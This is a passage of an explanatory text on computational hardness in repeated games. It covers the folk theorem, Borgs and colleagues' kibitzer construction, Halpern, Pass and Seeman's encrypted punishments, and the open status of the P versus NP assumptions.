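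In Sorin's game with one mixed equilibrium, for example, the players could use the schedule that gives payoffs of 0.8 and 0.6 instead of the equilibrium, which gives ⅔ and ½. The method weakens the case for playing an equilibrium of the single game, because two players with limited time may find it easier to work out a schedule and threats than to find such an equilibrium.

### Three players and a kibitzer

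Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, show that this advantage generally disappears with three or more players. One problem is calculating the minmax value when two players must punish a third without randomising jointly. They link this to colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match.

In their game, players 1 and 2 each name a point and a colour. Player 3 chooses one of these players and guesses which point that player named. Player 3 gets 1 if the guess is right, if players 1 and 2 gave the same point different colours, or if they gave neighbouring points the same colour. If a valid colouring of the n points exists, players 1 and 2 can use it and name points at random, which holds player 3 to 1/n. If none exists, player 3 can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Anyone who can calculate the minmax value precisely enough can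 therefore tell whether a valid colouring exists. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Players might still find an equilibrium without calculating the harshest threats. To rule out a general shortcut, Borgs and colleagues add a kibitzer, a spectator who gives advice, to an ordinary game. Each day the kibitzer picks one player and suggests an action. That player gives the kibitzer any points the suggestion would have gained, or receives any points it would have lost, and everyone else gets 0. For example, if two players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the kibitzer can pick player 1, suggest defecting and collect 1 point.

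The payoffs in this new game add to zero. The original players can each guarantee at least 0 by making a best reply in the original game, and the kibitzer can guarantee 0 by copying one player's mixture, so everyone gets 0 in equilibrium. If the original players departed from an equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer could profit from a gain that one of them had missed. So with discounted payoffs they must play an equilibrium of that game every day, with probability one. An efficient method for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would therefore also find equilibria of two-player one-shot games. Borgs and colleagues extend the argument to approximate equilibria, as long as the discount factor is not too close to 1.

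Repeated play leads to an equilibrium of the original game here only because the kibitzer turns every missed gain into a payment. The result shows that equilibria are hard to find, but it gives players in general no reason to prefer equilibria of the original game. It also means that with three or more players, no efficient learning rule, including those based on regret, can always be a best reply to itself.

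Typical games can be easy even when the worst case is hard. Andersen and Conitzer observe that a punishment only has to leave a player worse off for deviating. In their algorithm, each punisher picks a few actions at random and plays each with equal probability. The algorithm then searches for an outcome that gives every player at least as much as they could get under punishment. In a three-player game whose payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, these punishments hold a player to roughly ½. About one outcome in eight gives all three players more than that, so the search usually succeeds quickly. It usually fails in zero-sum games, such as the kibitzer's game.

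### Punishing in secret

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but reject the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that if players need efficient programs to carry out an equilibrium, players who deviate should face the same limit. They also let programs remember private information from one day to the next. An efficient algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium when payoffs are discounted, for any fixed number of players.

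The players start by following a schedule. If one deviates, the others use their moves to exchange a secret random number by public-key encryption, which lets people send secret messages without agreeing on a key beforehand. The deviator sees every move but can't work out the number. To punish the deviator, the others use the number to generate a long sequence of coordinated actions that looks random to the deviator. This achieves the joint randomisation that Aumann assumes, and linear programming can find the best joint punishment.

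Joint randomisation also changes the kibitzer's game, because the players no longer have to use a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In Osborne's game with payoffs of 6, 7, 2 and 0, both players can use the device that gives each an average of 5. A player who always chose the same action while the other followed the device would average 4⅔, so the kibitzer loses an average of ⅓ whatever the suggestion. Olivier Gossner had earlier used a similar strategy for three-player games without discounting.

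To make the threats credible, Halpern and colleagues shorten the punishments and replace the encryption keys regularly. For any given key, some efficient program already contains the secret needed to break it, so no key should be used long enough for that to matter much. Limits on computation help a group punish together, because the deviator cannot break the encryption, so their result further weakens the case for the stage equilibrium.

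### Do the hardness assumptions still stand?

The difficulty of PPAD problems and the security of public-key encryption are both unproved assumptions. Proving either would settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described that question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. A few days earlier, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains that this does not resolve the original question.

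The assumptions could also prove false while P versus NP remains unsettled. An efficient algorithm for PPAD problems would remove the obstacle that the kibitzer creates, and a way to break every public-key system would defeat Halpern and colleagues' method. Littman and Stone's algorithm and Dargaj and Simonsen's theorem don't depend on either assumption.
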